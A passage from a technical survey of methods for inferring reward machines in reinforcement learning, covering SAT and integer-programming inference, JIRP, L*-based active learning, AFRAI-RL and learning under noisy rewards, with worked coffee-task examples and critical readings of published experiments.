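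The three original coffee traces show how the formula works. For k = 1, the machine is in its only state both at the start and after c. In the log, o earns a reward of 0 at the start and 1 after c. Condition 5 therefore makes both R(u0, o, 0) and R(u0, o, 1) true, which condition 2 forbids. For k = 2, the formula has 32 variables: eight for next states, eight for rewards and 16 for the eight tree states. Exactly one machine over c and o satisfies the conditions, apart from renaming its states, and it is the same wrong machine that RPNI found. The short log caused this mistake, so even a perfect search can't avoid it.

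Adding traces can also leave several machines tied for smallest. With coo/010 and cco/001 added, no two-state machine fits, but twelve three-state machines do, and the solver may return any of them. Even the characteristic sample for RPNI leaves two three-state machines. One is correct, and the other moves from u0 to u1 on the first office visit, as if the agent had picked up coffee there. RPNI avoids the second machine only because it tries to merge o with ε before it tries c. An exact learner needs one more trace, oo/00, to rule it out.

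To look for such alternatives, an auditor can add a condition that excludes the returned machine and its renamings, then run the solver again with the same k. If the solver finds a machine that behaves differently, the log doesn't determine the reward, and a label sequence for which the two machines give different rewards is a good candidate for the next experiment.

### Integer programming and outside hints

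Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, use integer linear programming instead of SAT and don't need a labelling function. Their program assigns a machine state to the beginning and end of every raw step in the log. Two identical steps between the same machine states must earn the same reward. The search starts with two machine states and adds one whenever the program has no solution. Among the smallest solutions, it picks the one with the fewest transitions between different states. To save time, Hyde and Santos assume that the machine never returns to a state it has left, so a loop in the true machine becomes a chain of extra states.

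Solving time grew quickly as the tasks became more complex. In an office world, the solver needed about 0.1 seconds in total for the coffee task and 0.6 seconds for a similar task with mail. It needed about 4,200 seconds for delivering both and 12,000 seconds for visiting four rooms in order, although the logs for these two tasks held only about 39 and 44 traces. When the agent could fetch coffee and mail in either order, it sometimes settled on one order. The log then lacked traces of the other order, so the learned machine had fewer states.

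Intermediate rewards made the search much faster. Hyde and Santos built a breakfast task where the agent receives rewards and penalties for cooking, eating and leaving. The solver needed 4.4 seconds on average, but 1,103 seconds when the agent received the same total only at the end. In a longer version that included washing up, the solver needed 154 seconds with intermediate rewards and found no stable solution within 100,000 seconds without them. Intermediate rewards help because two histories with different rewards can be distinguished immediately, without waiting for a later event.

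*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) also infers machines from sequences of environment states and rewards. The transitions in these machines have logical formulas as conditions. The paper proves that the formula given to the solver is satisfiable exactly when such a machine fits the counterexamples.

Hints from outside the log can also narrow the search. In *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*, Neider, Gaglione and colleagues relied on a human expert for these hints. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues later generated them with the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each hint is an automaton that accepts the label sequences whose last step may earn a positive reward. The solver considers only machines that never give a positive reward at the end of a sequence the hint rejects. In the coffee task, the hint "only the first office visit after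 a pick-up can earn a reward" would exclude the wrong two-state machine even if the log lacked the trace coo/010.

A hint can be wrong, so the learner ignores it as soon as a trace contains a positive reward that the hint rules out. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues report that the hints sped up convergence by 30% in two simulated driving tasks, with five runs each. The drawback for an auditor is that, until a trace contradicts a hint, part of the inferred machine reflects the expert's or language model's prediction of the reward.

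### Cells that no trace reached

A complete machine also needs entries for events missing from the log, such as d, which does not appear in the first three coffee traces. Conditions 1 and 2 require the SAT solver to fill in these entries, and for the two-state machine it may return any of 16 possible columns for d.

The RPNI variant of Xu and colleagues always fills missing cells with its sink state and a fixed reward. If this reward is 0, the rule happens to fill in the coffee table correctly, because breaking a decoration leads to a state in which nothing earns a reward. From the four traces over c and o, the algorithm would return a machine equivalent to the true one without any data on broken decorations. But it would return the same machine if decorations had no effect on the reward. The auditor should therefore delete the cells filled in by this rule, even if they look plausible.

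### Inferring and acting in turn

A learner with access to the environment can extend its log as it goes. Xu and colleagues call their method joint inference of reward machines and policies (JIRP). It repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs an episode. It keeps a separate table of action values for each state of the hypothesis, and usually takes the action with the highest value but sometimes a random one.
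2. The learner compares the rewards in the episode with those that the hypothesis predicts.
3. If they differ, it stores the trace as a counterexample.
4. It infers a new minimal machine from all stored counterexamples, resets the action values and continues.

In the coffee task, the first hypothesis might have one state and predict a reward of 0 for everything. The agent explores until it happens to deliver coffee, and the trace co/01 contradicts the hypothesis. The smallest machine that fits this trace still has one state and gives a reward of 1 for every office visit. The agent then heads straight for the office, earns 0 and produces the next counterexample. No one-state machine fits both traces, so the third hypothesis has two states.

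As this example shows, a reward-seeking agent is good at exposing hypotheses that predict too much reward. It is much worse at exposing those that predict too little. If the hypothesis wrongly predicts that a second c loses the coffee, the agent has no reason to pick up a second cup, so cco/001 enters the log only when random actions produce it. The error hardly matters for an agent that only needs to deliver coffee, but it would mislead an auditor who reads the machine to find out what a second pick-up does.

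Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, JIRP eventually finds a machine that is correct on all attainable label sequences. The theorem depends on the hypotheses being minimal. The true machine fits every counterexample, so a minimal hypothesis never has more states than the true machine. Each new hypothesis also differs from all earlier ones, because it fits the counterexamples that refuted them. There are only finitely many machines of this size for a finite set of rewards, so the sequence of hypotheses must end. It can't end with a machine that is wrong on an attainable sequence, because random exploration would eventually produce a counterexample, provided the episodes are long enough.

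The previous section gave the episode length that the theorem requires, 2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1 steps for |M| environment states and |A| machine states. The exponential comes from tracking where the agent might be. Different routes can produce the same label sequence but end in different cells, so the proof uses the set of all possible current cells to determine which labels can come next. There are up to 2^|M| such sets. Combining them with the states of a reward machine and one extra state for incorrect rewards gives an automaton with up to 2^|M| · (|A| + 1) states. The proof builds one such automaton for the true machine and one for the hypothesis. By a textbook theorem, two different automata with n₁ and n₂ states disagree on some sequence of at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 symbols. Substituting the maximum size for both n₁ and n₂ gives the formula.

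For the coffee grid, a simpler argument gives a far smaller bound than this formula's 2.6 × 10^33 steps. It tracks the agent's actual cell, rather than a set of possible cells, together with the current states of the true machine and the hypothesis. There are at most |M| · |A|² combinations of these three. If a combination occurs twice before the first wrong prediction, the agent could have skipped the steps between the two occurrences and still reached the error. The shortest trajectory that exposes an error therefore has at most 108 × 3² = 972 steps.

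Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues also state a polynomial requirement on episode length for their own algorithm, in a proof that first assumes every label sequence is attainable. Apart from a term that depends on the size of the hints, the required length is |M| · (|A| + 1)², or 1,728 steps for the coffee grid. All these figures concern the length of one episode and don't limit how many episodes the agent needs before it finds the decisive trajectory.

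### The JIRP experiments

Xu and colleagues tested JIRP on the driving task, four office tasks and four tasks in a 21-by-21 grid modelled on Minecraft. In the grid tasks, the agent collects materials and uses tools in a given order. They compared JIRP with Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, and with a hierarchical method. The Q-learning agent had a memory bit for each event that recorded whether the event had occurred. In the hierarchical method, a controller chose the next event to aim for and neural networks chose the actions. The results come from ten runs of each method.

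| Scenario | Episode length | JIRP reached an optimal policy within | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 100 steps | 100,000 steps | Close to zero reward for up to 2,000,000 steps |
| Office | 1,000 steps | 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft | 400 steps | 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimal reward within 600,000 steps |

(The paper's introduction gives 60% for the Minecraft baselines as well.)

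The gap is large, but the baseline with memory bits records only which events have occurred, not their order. In the coffee table, the histories o, c and c, o set the same two bits, but the next office visit earns 1 after the first history and 0 after the second. The baseline can't learn to tell these histories apart, however long it trains. The experiments therefore show that an agent benefits greatly from a memory suited to the task, but not how JIRP compares with other methods that can remember order.

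The theorem also doesn't cover these experiments. To save time, Xu and colleagues changed the basic algorithm so that the learner inferred a new machine only after every 30 or 100 episodes, copied action values between equivalent states of successive hypotheses, and used RPNI instead of a SAT solver. They prove that the first two changes preserve the guarantee, but using RPNI removes it. RPNI's hypotheses can have more states than the true machine, so the argument that the learner must eventually stop producing new hypotheses no longer applies.

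The agents still reached optimal policies, and the inferred driving machine differed from the true one only on sequences that cannot occur. But someone reading its diagram to learn the traffic rules would have to work out which transitions are possible on the roads.

In *Hybrid Offline Passive Grammatical Inference and Online Planning for Non-Markovian Tasks*, Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues avoid the loop by running RPNI once on a fixed set of successful and failed trajectories, then training the agent with Q-learning on the product. In office and Minecraft grids, they report higher reward per unit of time than JIRP and two methods based on L*, an active inference algorithm. Their learner starts with examples of success and failure that the other methods have to find, so the comparison mainly shows the value of a good log. The automaton that RPNI returns is not necessarily the smallest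 one that fits the log, although they describe it as minimal. Gold showed that finding the smallest is NP-hard, so RPNI, which runs in polynomial time, cannot always find it unless P = NP.

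## Learning a machine by running experiments

A learner that can run experiments can choose a label sequence, have an agent produce it and record the rewards, rather than wait for the trace it needs to appear in a log. Most methods for choosing these sequences derive from the L* algorithm. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L* for automata that accept or reject sequences, and later researchers adapted it to machines with outputs.

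L* needs a teacher who answers two kinds of questions. For a membership query, the teacher gives the rewards that a label sequence earns. For an equivalence query, the teacher confirms that the current hypothesis is right or gives a counterexample.

### The observation table

L* stores the answers in an observation table. Each row represents a prefix (a label sequence that has already happened) and each column a suffix (a label sequence that follows it). The cell T(s, e) holds the rewards the agent receives during suffix e after prefix s. In the coffee task, the cell for prefix c and suffix o contains 1.

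The table is a finite version of the Myhill–Nerode rule, by which two histories lead to the same state if every continuation earns the same rewards after both. L* can't try every continuation, so it compares prefixes only on the suffixes in the table, and adds a suffix when it finds that the existing ones fail to separate prefixes that lead to different states.

Some prefixes form a set S, whose members stand for the states found so far. The other rows are extensions of these members by one label. Before L* can read a machine off the table, the table has to meet two conditions:

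- It must be closed. For every s in S and every label ℓ, the row of sℓ must equal the row of some member of S. If it doesn't, a transition leads to a state that S lacks, and L* adds sℓ to S.
- It must be consistent. If two members of S have equal rows, their rows must still be equal after the same label extends both. If s₁ℓ and s₂ℓ differ on a suffix e, L* adds the suffix ℓe, which separates s₁ from s₂.

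The hypothesis then has one state for each distinct row in S. From the state for s, label ℓ leads to the state with the same row as sℓ, and the reward is T(s, ℓ). L* starts with each label as a suffix so that the table includes these rewards.

### L* on the coffee task

At first, S contains only the empty sequence ε, and the suffixes are c, o and d. The row of ε is 0, 0, 0, because no single event earns a reward at the start of an episode. The extensions o and d also have this row. The row of c is 0, 1, 0, which no member of S shares, so the table isn't closed. L* moves c into S and adds its extensions cc, co and cd.

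| Prefix | c | o | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε (in S) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c (in S) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| co | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cd | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every extension now matches ε or c, so the table is closed. It is also consistent, because the two members of S have different rows. The resulting hypothesis, H1, has two states:

| State | c | o | d |
|---|---|---|---|
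| A (start) | B, 0 | A, 0 | A, 0 |
| B (carrying coffee) | B, 0 | A, 1 | A, 0 |

H1 reproduces all 21 cells. Because L* had tried cco, H1 also handles a second pick-up correctly, which the two-state machine that RPNI built from three traces does not. But H1 has no state in which the agent can earn no more reward. In H1, the agent can fetch another cup after a delivery and earn another 1. Breaking a decoration doesn't prevent later deliveries either, and at most makes the agent lose the cup it is carrying and have to fetch a new one.

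Suppose the teacher rejects H1 with the counterexample dco. H1 predicts the rewards 0, 0, 1, but the task gives 0, 0, 0, so H1 must enter the wrong state somewhere in this sequence. To find where, the learner replaces a prefix of the sequence with the member of S that reaches the same state in H1. In H1, d leads back to the start, so the learner replaces d with ε. This leaves co, whose last event earns 1 in the task instead of 0. The prefixes d and ε therefore lead to different states, and the suffix co distinguishes them.

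L* adds co as a fourth suffix. This suffix yields rewards 0, 1 after the prefixes ε, c, o and cc, but 0, 0 after d, co and cd. The row of d no longer matches the row of any member of S, so L* moves d into S and adds rows for dc, do and dd.

| Prefix | c | o | d | co | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε (in S) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | u0 |
| c (in S) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | u1 |
| d (in S) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | u2 |
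| o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | u0 |
| cc | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | u1 |
| co | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | u2 |
| cd | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | u2 |
| dc | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | u2 |
| do | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | u2 |
| dd | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | u2 |

The table is closed and consistent again. Its three distinct rows give exactly the coffee machine from the first section, and the teacher answers "yes".

A reward-seeking agent that relied on H1 would probably produce a different counterexample, coco, because H1 predicts a reward for the second delivery. The same replacement procedure would yield the suffix co, so the learner would arrive at the same machine.

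In Angluin's original version, the learner adds every prefix of the counterexample to S instead of looking for one suffix. For dco, these prefixes are d, dc and dco. The table then fails the consistency condition because the rows of ε and d are equal, but o earns 1 after c and 0 after dc. L* therefore puts the label c before the suffix o and adds co, the same suffix as before. The learner gets the same machine, but its table has 16 rows instead of ten.

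The ten-row table has 40 cells but only 37 different label sequences, because some cells share a sequence. For example, prefix ε with suffix co and prefix c with suffix o both give co. A run of ccco also reveals the rewards for c, cc and ccc, so the agent could fill the table with 21 successful runs. RPNI used seven traces in the previous section, but only someone who already knew the machine could have picked them.

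### How many queries L* needs

Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so L* needs at most n equivalence queries to learn a machine with n states, including the last one, which confirms that the learned machine is correct. The University of Oxford's lecture notes *DFA learning* prove this and also show that learning an accept-or-reject automaton takes at most n²(k + 1) + n log m membership queries, where k is the number of labels and m is the number of events in the longest counterexample.

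For a machine with outputs, the table starts with k suffixes instead of one, and each counterexample adds one more, so the table has at most n + k − 1 columns. It has at most nk + 1 rows, one for ε and one for each transition. For the coffee task, that is at most 10 rows and 5 columns, or 50 cells.

The logarithm comes from a binary search for the decisive suffix. *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning* credits Rivest and Schapire (1993) with showing that one suffix is enough and can be found with about log m queries. A counterexample with 1,000 events takes about ten extra queries this way, whereas Angluin's version could add as many as 1,000 prefixes to S, each with its own extensions. Kruger writes in *How to handle long counterexamples* that the best algorithms of the past thirty years all have a worst case of order kn² + n log m.

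Long counterexamples are common in practice. Frits Vaandrager warns, in an article reproduced in D'Souza's *Model Learning* (2020), that counterexamples from monitoring a running system can be extremely long and are rarely minimal. An agent that finds an error in the middle of a long episode produces this kind of counterexample.

### When the teacher is an environment

Software engineers use L* on devices that accept inputs directly. Vaandrager describes researchers who learned models of bank cards with four to eight states, using between 855 and 1,696 queries per card. For each query, a program resets the card, sends a sequence of commands and records the responses.

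A reinforcement-learning agent chooses actions whose effects are uncertain, and the label it observes depends on where it ends up, so it can't directly choose a label such as "office". To answer the membership query dco, it has to reach a decoration (d), then a coffee machine (c) and then the office (o), without triggering any other event on the way. If it walks through the office too early, it produces doco, which answers a different query. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore identifies membership queries as the part of L* that causes trouble in reinforcement learning.

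How a learner can overcome this depends mainly on whether it knows the environment's transition probabilities.

### Computing a strategy from a known model

Rens and colleagues assume that only the reward function is unknown. They treat each membership query as a planning problem. For a query of length k, they build a model whose states are pairs (s, i), where s is the environment state and i counts how many of the queried labels the agent has produced. The next correct label raises i by one, and an empty label leaves it unchanged. If the agent produces a wrong label, the attempt fails and the agent resets. When i reaches k, the agent has produced the full sequence and knows the rewards for that sequence.

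A program called STORM, which computes probabilities and expected numbers of steps in models of this kind, then finds the best strategy in polynomial time. Rens and colleagues define "best" in two ways. The MAX strategy has the highest probability of producing the sequence in one attempt, and the MIN strategy has the lowest expected number of steps, including failed attempts and resets.

These can differ a lot. Suppose a short route takes five steps and works half the time, while a detour takes 40 steps and works 90% of the time. MAX chooses the detour. If failures happen at the last step and a reset takes one step, the detour takes about 45 steps on average to succeed and the short route takes 11, so MIN chooses the short route. Rens and colleagues used MIN in all their experiments.

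The learner can also use the model to identify queries that the agent cannot carry out. In the building where the agent can reach the office only through the coffee location, the highest probability of producing o without c is 0. The learner can compute this without any attempts, but it still has no reward to enter in the table.

They tested the method on three small tasks. In each of them, the agent stayed stuck in its cell on 5% of its moves.

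- In the treasure task, the agent obtains a map, buys equipment or hires a guide, collects a treasure and sells it. Each step in the right order has its own reward. With a guide, for example, the four rewards are 10, 70, 95 and 180.
- In the office task, a robot asks the occupants of two offices what they want, fetches mail or a doughnut and delivers it to the right person.
- The cube task takes place on a grid of 5 by 5 cells, where two cells produce the event a and two produce b.

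| Task | Events | Best average reward per step | Membership queries | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 5 | 9.884 | 835 | 509 |
| Office | 9 | 0.383 | 6,060 | 152 |
| Cube | 2 | 0.1624 | 850 | 248 |

The query counts are averages over several trials. Rens and colleagues report that the learner found the correct machine in these tasks. For the office and cube tasks, the learned machine was smaller than the one they had written themselves, because L* always returns a minimal machine. The learned cube machine had six states instead of seven.

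The counterexample counts are puzzling. The treasure machine has five states, so at most four of its 509 counterexamples can have led to a larger hypothesis. Either nearly all of them were redundant, or the count includes something else.

Rens and colleagues also report that their agent earned far more reward than a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values. They gave the network the current event and how many times each earlier event had occurred, but not the order of those events. In the treasure task, its input didn't show whether the agent had found the treasure before or after buying equipment. The network also had to learn how the grid works, while their agent had an exact model. In the 2021 conference version of the paper, Rens and colleagues suggest that the network's very uneven results depended on whether it happened to encounter the right sequence of events.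 The comparison is a weak test of L* against other learners, but the experiments show that an agent can answer thousands of membership queries in a slightly random environment.

The method also needs the agent's action and its cell to determine the label. In the office task, an occupant wants mail or a doughnut with equal probability, so Rens and colleagues had to model this choice as a random move of the robot to one of two cells, each with its own label.

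### Training an agent to answer queries

AFRAI-RL (active finite reward automaton inference and reinforcement learning), a 2020 method by Xu and colleagues, works without a model of the environment. The agent must learn by trial and error how to produce each queried sequence, so it needs an incentive to try.

To answer each query, the learner builds a temporary reward machine. For the label sequence dco, this machine has four states in a chain and gives the agent a reward of 1 for d, another for c after that, and another for the final o. The agent learns from these artificial rewards, and the real rewards of the sequence are the answer to the query.

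The agent keeps two tables of action values. It learns the first from the artificial rewards, with values that depend on the cell and the agent's progress along the query. It learns the second from the rewards of the real task, with values that depend on the cell and the state of the hypothesis. When the observation table is closed and consistent, the agent switches to the second table and pursues the real reward until a trace contradicts the hypothesis. At each step, the agent updates its values for every state of the machine in use, because the label determines what that machine would have done in each state.

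The artificial rewards, however, don't penalize a wrong label, which just leaves the temporary machine in its current state. For the query dco, the agent can collect all three rewards by producing d, o, c, o, which doesn't answer the query. Training may even make this mistake more frequent if the shortest route to the coffee machine passes through the office. The planning model of Rens and colleagues avoids the problem because any wrong event ends the attempt.

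AFRAI-RL also includes rewards in its queries alongside the labels, for example "does dco earn 0, 0, 1?", and the answer is yes or no. Xu and colleagues turn the reward machine into an automaton that reads pairs of labels and rewards and accepts exactly the traces that the machine can produce. This makes the learning problem larger. With two possible rewards, the coffee task has six pairs instead of three labels, and the automaton has a fourth state for wrong rewards, so the term kn² in the query bound grows from 27 to 96.

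One observation can answer several of these queries, though. If the agent observes the labels dco with rewards 0, 0, 0, the learner can answer "yes" for this trace and "no" for every other reward sequence with the same labels. So the learner searches the stored traces before it runs the agent again.

### The AFRAI-RL experiments

Xu and colleagues compared AFRAI-RL with three other methods on three office tasks and two crafting tasks. JIRP, the passive method from the previous section, used a SAT solver here. LRM ("learning reward machines") is a method Toro Icarte and colleagues published in 2019. PPO2 trains a neural network, which in these experiments received a history of the agent's past states.

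In the office tasks, the agent had to visit the places a, b and c in a given order. In the crafting tasks, it had to gather materials in order and take them to a workbench. On every move, the agent had a 5% chance of slipping to each side. The table shows roughly how many training steps the methods needed to reach an optimal policy, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Required order | Episode length | Step limit | AFRAI-RL | JIRP |
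|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office 1 | a, b, a, c | 200 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | Not reached |
| Office 2 | b, c, a, b, c, a | 800 | 2,000,000 | 1,800,000 | Not reached |
| Office 3 | c, b, a, b, c, a | 800 | 6,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 4,500,000 |
| Hammer | String, stone, iron, stone, workbench | 400 | 400,000 | 190,000 | Not reached |
| Spear | String, stone, wood, string, workbench | 400 | 250,000 | 170,000 | Not reached |

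LRM and PPO2 didn't reach an optimal policy within the step limit on any of the five tasks.

The paper's introduction claims that AFRAI-RL converges "88.8% faster" than the baselines in the worst case. This figure seems to come from the third office task, where AFRAI-RL needed 4.0 million steps and JIRP needed 4.5 million. AFRAI-RL therefore needed about 89% as many steps as JIRP, or about 11% fewer.

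The step limits also affect the comparison. In the second office task, training stopped only 200,000 steps after AFRAI-RL converged. JIRP might have converged shortly afterwards, as it did in the third task, where the limit was more generous. The first office task is better evidence for active queries, because JIRP still hadn't succeeded after five times as many steps as AFRAI-RL needed.

### Queries without an answer

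The weak point of AFRAI-RL is that it defaults to "no" when a query remains unanswered after C episodes (500 in the experiments). Gaon and Brafman used a similar cut-off in 2020 but did not train the agent to answer the query.

Such a "no" may only mean that the agent never produced the sequence, not that it saw other rewards. Xu and colleagues define the rewards of the hypothesis as 1 where the observation table says "yes" and 0 otherwise, so a sequence that the agent never produced gets a 0, just like one that earns nothing.

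This leads to a mistake more often when the sequence is harder to produce. If the agent has a 1% chance of producing it in each episode, the probability of 500 failures in a row is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. With a 0.1% chance per episode, it is about 61%. Training on the artificial rewards should raise the agent's chances over successive episodes, but only if the agent sometimes gets far enough to collect those rewards.

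Later observations can correct a default answer. Xu and colleagues rely on these corrections to prove that AFRAI-RL eventually learns a machine that is right on all attainable sequences, given the same episode length as for JIRP.

But the wrong answer can delay the correction, because a reward-seeking agent rarely discovers that a hypothesis predicts too little reward. If the learner has wrongly recorded that a delivery earns nothing, only random actions or a later query that happens to contain the same events can reveal the mistake. If training stops first, the error stays in the machine.

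The published experiments hardly tested this rule. AFRAI-RL converged after about 190,000 steps on the hammer task, the equivalent of 475 full-length episodes, and after the equivalent of 425 on the spear task. If these totals include the query episodes, no query on either task can have used up its 500 episodes before the agent found the optimal policy, and at most two can have done so in the first office task.

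Raising C makes false answers rarer but makes the learner spend more steps on impossible queries. With episodes of 800 steps, it takes 400,000 steps to give up on each one. A safer design would give the table a third value, "unknown". Learning theorists have already studied teachers who may answer "I don't know".

The published pseudocode stores queries that the agent refuted together with queries that ran out of time, so an auditor has no separate list of the default "no" answers. Suspicious cases are still easy to recognise because an attainable label sequence has exactly one correct reward sequence. If every candidate reward sequence is marked "no" in the table, at least one of those answers is a default.

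### Searching for a path in the model

In *Active Grammatical Inference for Non-Markovian Planning* (2022), Topper, Atia and colleagues return to the setting where the learner knows the environment but not the reward. They answer a membership query by looking for a path through the model, one event at a time. For dco, the search first blocks all cells with events other than d and finds the decorations the agent can reach. It then blocks all cells with events other than c and finds the coffee machines reachable from those decorations, and then does the same for the office.

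This is simpler than the planning of Rens and colleagues because the search only has to find a possible path, not a likely one. The learner then gets the reward for that path from the model. This works in a simulator that can report the reward for any chosen path, but a real robot would have to succeed in following the path first. Topper and colleagues also assume that every label sequence is possible, which is false in the building with one door.

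They prove that the same question becomes NP-complete if the agent's choice of action may depend only on its current cell. On the coffee grid, such an agent can't go left from cell (4,6) before fetching coffee and down from it afterwards. It would need a second route that avoids the first, and finding separate routes through given places is known to be NP-complete. The search described above avoids this difficulty because it can choose different actions in the same cell before and after each event. AFRAI-RL's query policy also avoids it, because the policy depends on the agent's progress as well as its cell.

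Topper and colleagues compared their method with JIRP and AFRAI-RL on three tasks and counted how often each method found exactly the right automaton.

| Task | Training steps | Topper and colleagues | AFRAI-RL | JIRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee without breaking decorations | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Patrol the office repeatedly | 20,000 | 100% | 85% | 0% |
| Build a spear from three materials in any order | 10,000 | 100% | 5% | 0% |

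The model gives Topper and colleagues' method a large advantage. It lets the learner check each hypothesis on all label sequences of up to five events, and they credit these extra checks for the perfect score. The budgets were also tight for methods that have to learn how the environment works. The spear task allowed 100 episodes of 100 steps, while AFRAI-RL had needed about 170,000 steps for the fixed-order version in its own paper.

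The 5% is the most useful result for an auditor. Topper and colleagues note that AFRAI-RL looked competitive on the spear task when they plotted reward against the number of samples, although it almost never had the right automaton. They attribute its competitive showing partly to how they counted samples, since the total for their own method included all the short sequences used for checking. Even so, a good score is poor evidence that an agent has inferred the reward correctly.

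### When to prefer experiments to logs

Experiments are most useful for branches that an agent rarely enters on its own, such as the one that follows breaking a decoration. To run experiments, the auditor needs access to the running reward function, a reliable reset and an environment where failed attempts take little time and do little harm. If the auditor also has an accurate model of the environment, the planning methods are better than AFRAI-RL because they can distinguish a difficult query from an impossible one.

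When mistakes are harmful, learning from a log may be the better choice. L* chooses queries to learn about the machine, regardless of their effect on the environment. In 15 of the 21 runs that fill the table for the coffee task, the agent breaks at least one decoration, and it breaks 22 in total. This is harmless in a simulator but not in a real office. Rens and colleagues name learning reward machines safely in unsafe environments as an open challenge.

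Sometimes no numerical reward is available, but a person can say which of two outcomes is better. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) adapts L* to this case. The learner asks for comparisons between label sequences instead of their rewards.

An auditor who already has a log can also use it as a partial teacher. L* fills in the cells whose values can be determined from the log, and the auditor runs experiments to fill in the rest. In the table for the coffee task, for example, the four traces over c and o from the previous section determine the values for nine of the 37 label sequences. Only four of the other 28 can be run without breaking a decoration, so the auditor might start with those and use a simulator for the rest.

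## When rewards or event detectors are noisy

Exact learners reproduce every reward in their data, including the wrong ones. For example, a machine with three states fits a log of the coffee task with the traces coco/0100, cooco/01000, ooco/0001 and oco/001. If a logging error turns the last trace into oco/000, the smallest machine that fits has four states. It includes a false rule that the first delivery earns no reward after one visit to the office without coffee, but does after two. If the log also contains a correct copy of oco/001, no machine fits.

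Even a low error rate often causes this. If each recorded reward has a 1% chance of being wrong, the 28-event characteristic sample for the coffee task contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.99^28, or about 25%. Wrong labels have the same effect. If the detector misses the coffee in the trace co/01, the log will contain an office visit without coffee that earned a reward of 1.

Researchers have mostly treated noisy rewards and noisy detectors as separate problems, and their solutions have little in common.

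### Rewards drawn from a distribution

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) replaces each number in a reward machine's table with a probability distribution over a bounded interval. The next machine state still depends only on the current state and the label. In the paper's main example, an agent finds equipment, digs up gold or platinum and sells it at a market, where the reward varies with the purity of the ore and the day's prices.

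A learner needs only the mean of each distribution to find the best policy. A policy's expected return is the discounted sum of its expected rewards, and the reward drawn at one step affects neither the environment nor the next machine state. Replacing every distribution with its mean therefore doesn't change any policy's expected return. Corazza and colleagues call two machines equivalent in expectation if they give the same mean rewards on every label sequence, and prove that such machines have the same optimal policy.

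A delivery that always earns 1 has the same expected reward as one that earns 0 or 2 with equal probability. An auditor may still care about the difference, and has to look at the spread of the raw rewards in each cell to detect it.

Their algorithm, stochastic reward machine inference (SRMI), extends JIRP, the method that alternates between acting and exact inference. It needs to know a bound ε on the noise, such as the measurement tolerance of a sensor. If the noise is symmetric, no reward lies further than ε from its mean. SRMI repeats four steps:

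1. The agent runs an episode with the current hypothesis, and the learner stores the trace.
2. If a reward lies more than ε from the mean that the hypothesis predicts, the trace is a counterexample. The learner first tries to repair the hypothesis by shifting its means without changing any transitions.
3. If no shift works, a constraint solver finds the smallest machine that fits all counterexamples to within ε.
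4. The learner re-estimates the means from all stored traces that are consistent with the hypothesis.

The solver's formula resembles the one for exact inference, except that each cell has a real-valued unknown m(p, ℓ) for its mean and the condition on rewards becomes |m(p, ℓ) − r| ≤ ε.

Step 4 is necessary because the solver can return a poor mean. In an example from Corazza and colleagues, rewards range from 0 to 1 for one label and from 10 to 100 for another. The bound is then 45, so the solver can return any mean from −44 to 45 for the first label.

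For symmetric noise, the new estimate is the midpoint between the smallest and largest observed rewards, because the average can be more than the noise bound ε from one of them. If ε is 0.2 and four deliveries earned 0.85, 1.15, 1.15 and 1.15, the average is 1.075, which is 0.225 from the first reward. The midpoint is 1.0, which is within 0.2 of all four.

### When noise hides a difference

Suppose the agent earns between 0.8 and 1.2 for a delivery and between −0.2 and 0.2 for every other step, and ε is 0.2. The agent visits the office without coffee and earns 0.1, then visits it with coffee and earns 0.9. A one-state machine would need a single mean for o within 0.2 of both rewards, which is impossible because the mean would have to be at most 0.3 and at least 0.7. SRMI therefore adds a second state after one visit of each kind.

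The ranges may also overlap. If a delivery earns between 0.1 and 0.5 instead, two rewards rule out a shared mean only if they differ by more than 0.4. With uniform noise, about 28% of pairs with one reward from each range differ by that much, so SRMI needs a few more visits.

But suppose an office visit earns between 0.1 and 0.2 without coffee and between 0 and 1 with coffee, again uniformly. The bound is 0.5, and a one-state machine with a mean of 0.5 for o fits every reward that can occur. SRMI looks for the smallest machine, so it never adds the second state. The agent concludes that it can skip the coffee, although an office visit without coffee earns only 0.15 on average.

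Corazza and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that two reward distributions have the same mean if an interval of width 2ε can cover both their ranges. The two uniform distributions above are their example of a violation. A reward between 0.1 and 0.9 and another between 0 and 1 satisfy the assumption because both have a mean of 0.5, so the learner doesn't need to separate them.

They are "convinced" that many practical tasks meet this requirement, but an auditor should check it. The bound comes from the noisiest reward in the whole task, so one very noisy reward can hide differences between all the others. Rewards of 0 and 1 are also a common problem. If a delivery earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 otherwise, a mean of 0.5 fits both outcomes, and it also fits an office visit that never earns anything. The average rewards in the log, 0.9 and 0, separate the two cases. SRMI doesn't detect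 this difference because it checks only whether a reward is possible, not how often it occurs.

If the assumption holds and the agent keeps exploring, SRMI converges to a machine that is equivalent in expectation to the true one. Corazza and colleagues tested SRMI on the mining task and on a farming task, where the agent plants, waters, harvests and sells a crop. Using ten runs per method, they compared it with JIRP and a simpler method that replays each counterexample several times, averages the rewards and then runs JIRP's exact learner.

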